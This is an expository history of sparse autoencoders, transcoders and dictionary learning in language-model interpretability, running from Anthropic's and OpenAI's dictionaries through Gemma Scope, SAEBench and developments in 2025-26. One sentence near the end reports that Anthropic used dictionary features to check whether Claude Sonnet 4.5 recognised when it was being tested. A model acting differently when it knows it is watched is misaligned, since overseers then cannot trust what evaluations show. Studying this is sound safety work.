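Anthropic's largest dictionary became more than 250 times as wide in under eight months. In *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a member of the Pythia group noted that the Claude autoencoders were still almost identical in design to those both groups had used eight months earlier. The commenter worried about naming features after their strongest examples, estimating by eye that fewer than 10% of the "Golden Gate Bridge" feature's activations seemed strong enough to fit that label. The commenter also doubted that the method could find a particular feature someone was looking for, an ability that would matter a great deal for safety.

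Willison (2024) reported in *Extracting Concepts from GPT-4* that OpenAI's release included code and a tool for browsing features. Outside researchers could look at the features found in GPT-4 and Claude but could not run experiments on the models themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic had also concentrated on the residual stream at a single layer, so their dictionaries could not show how features in one layer give rise to features in another.

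Google DeepMind tried to fill both gaps with a public set of dictionaries for models that anyone could download. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024) described more than 400 autoencoders, covering every layer of the two smaller Gemma 2 models and selected layers of the largest. For each layer, the team trained dictionaries on the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream. They hoped this would let researchers trace circuits made of dictionary features, as Marks and colleagues had done on smaller models earlier in 2024.

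The project used more than 20% as much computation as training GPT-3. It also filled about 20 pebibytes (over 20 million gigabytes) of disk space with activations. Storing them for up to 100 days was at least ten times cheaper than regenerating them. Few university groups could have afforded this, so the public release probably helped outside researchers more than another description of the method would have.

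Lieberum and colleagues warned that many of the 30 million features probably overlapped, and that researchers had not agreed on a reliable measure of a dictionary's quality. Researchers had already produced tens of millions of features by the time *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) introduced a shared benchmark, with results for hundreds of open autoencoders.

Companies also began to build on the method. A researcher at the software firm Notion used similar techniques between December 2023 and February 2024 to break down and edit representations of text. In September 2024, the start-up Goodfire released a chat interface that let users adjust the features of Llama-3-8B and see how its answers changed. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3* cites both of the 2023 papers.

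### Transcoders

A sparse autoencoder describes a layer's activations, but not how the layer computed them. The Pythia group had run into this limit when they tried to connect features across an MLP layer. In 2024, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, tested an alternative that researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere had suggested. A transcoder looks like a sparse autoencoder, but it takes an MLP layer's input and learns to produce that layer's output:

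$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad TC(x) = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}$$

$$L = \|MLP(x) - TC(x)\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

A transcoder differs from an ordinary autoencoder only in comparing its output with $MLP(x)$ instead of $x$. It is a wider replacement for the MLP layer, with only a few units active at a time.

This makes connections between layers much simpler to calculate. Suppose feature $i$ in one transcoder has strength $z_i$ and decoder direction $d_i$, and feature $j$ in a later transcoder has encoder direction $e_j$. Through the residual stream, feature $i$ directly adds

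$$z_i\,(d_i \cdot e_j)$$

to the input of feature $j$. If the dot product is 0.5 and the earlier feature has a strength of 3, it adds 1.5. The strength depends on the text, but the dot product is the same for every input.

With ordinary autoencoders, researchers might find that a feature for Polish surnames activates a later feature in one sentence, but they would not know whether English surnames could activate that later feature in another. The fixed dot products help answer such questions, although some of them will be interference weights, and information can also reach the later feature through attention heads.

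Dunefsky and colleagues compared 50 randomly chosen transcoder features with 50 from an ordinary autoencoder on the same layer of Pythia-410M, without knowing which were which. They found 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the autoencoder features interpretable, too small a difference to mean much. But 16 of those 38 autoencoder features seemed to fire on a single token whatever the context, compared with 6 of the 41 transcoder features. Since even random networks produce single-token features, the transcoder may have found more interesting structure than the autoencoder, despite the similar totals.

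In three models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, the transcoders also preserved the models' predictions at least as well as autoencoders with similar sparsity. This comparison may favour transcoders slightly, because the researchers tuned the learning rate on transcoders and then used it for both. A transcoder could also match an MLP layer's output but compute it differently, and its circuits would then describe the transcoder rather than the original model.

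### Why the method spread so quickly

Low cost helped. Cunningham and colleagues could train an autoencoder in under an hour on one GPU, and Bloom's later ones would have cost a dollar or two each at the price Bloom gave, so students could get a result within a short project. But cost can't be the whole explanation, because Yun and colleagues had found interpretable directions in BERT in 2021, and interpretability researchers did not take up dictionary learning in large numbers then. By late 2023, researchers also had a reason to expect superposition, from the toy models, and two sets of results that compared features with neurons.

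Open code probably mattered more than cost. Cunningham and Smith had released theirs in June 2023, and Nanda, Bloom and others later released trained dictionaries as well as code. Openness also helped catch errors, as when a stranger spotted a mistake overnight in Bloom's work with ghost gradients.

Anthropic published browsable pages for the features of 90 dictionaries, which made the results easy to inspect. Callum McDougall reproduced the design as a tool that Bloom and Neuronpedia then used. Such pages may have made the method more persuasive than the evidence justified, because they prominently show strongly activating examples, which often look coherent even for random directions.

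Personal connections may explain as much of the rapid uptake as any of these factors. Sharkey supervised both the Pythia project and the Whisper study. Nanda supervised the attention project, mentored Bloom alongside Arthur Conmy, and co-authored the papers on gated autoencoders, transcoders and Gemma Scope. Much of the early work outside the large laboratories came through MATS. The uptake reflects the choices of a fairly small, closely connected group, so it is not strong evidence that many researchers had judged the method independently.

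### Dictionaries in 2025 and 2026

The laboratories' priorities diverged in 2025. After negative results on practical tasks that March, Google DeepMind's interpretability team said it would give lower priority to fundamental research on sparse autoencoders, but it continued to produce them. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) describes Gemma Scope 2, which Google released in 2025 with autoencoders and transcoders for Gemma 3 models of 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

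Anthropic continued to build on the method. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues used a form of transcoder as their dictionaries to trace how a model names a state capital. They drew the results as attribution graphs, showing which features contributed to one another and to the model's answer. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic also used dictionary features to look for signs that the model recognised when it was being tested, and published the study in the model's system card in September 2025. In its most prominent interpretability work that year, OpenAI instead trained models with sparse weights.

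By November 2026, dictionaries had become one of several interpretability tools. Neuronpedia's *Introduction* still lists sparse autoencoders, transcoders and attribution graphs alongside newer methods, including one that translates a model's activations directly into plain English. The site also offers 8.6 million MLP neurons from 10 models, so the units that dictionaries were meant to replace are still in use.
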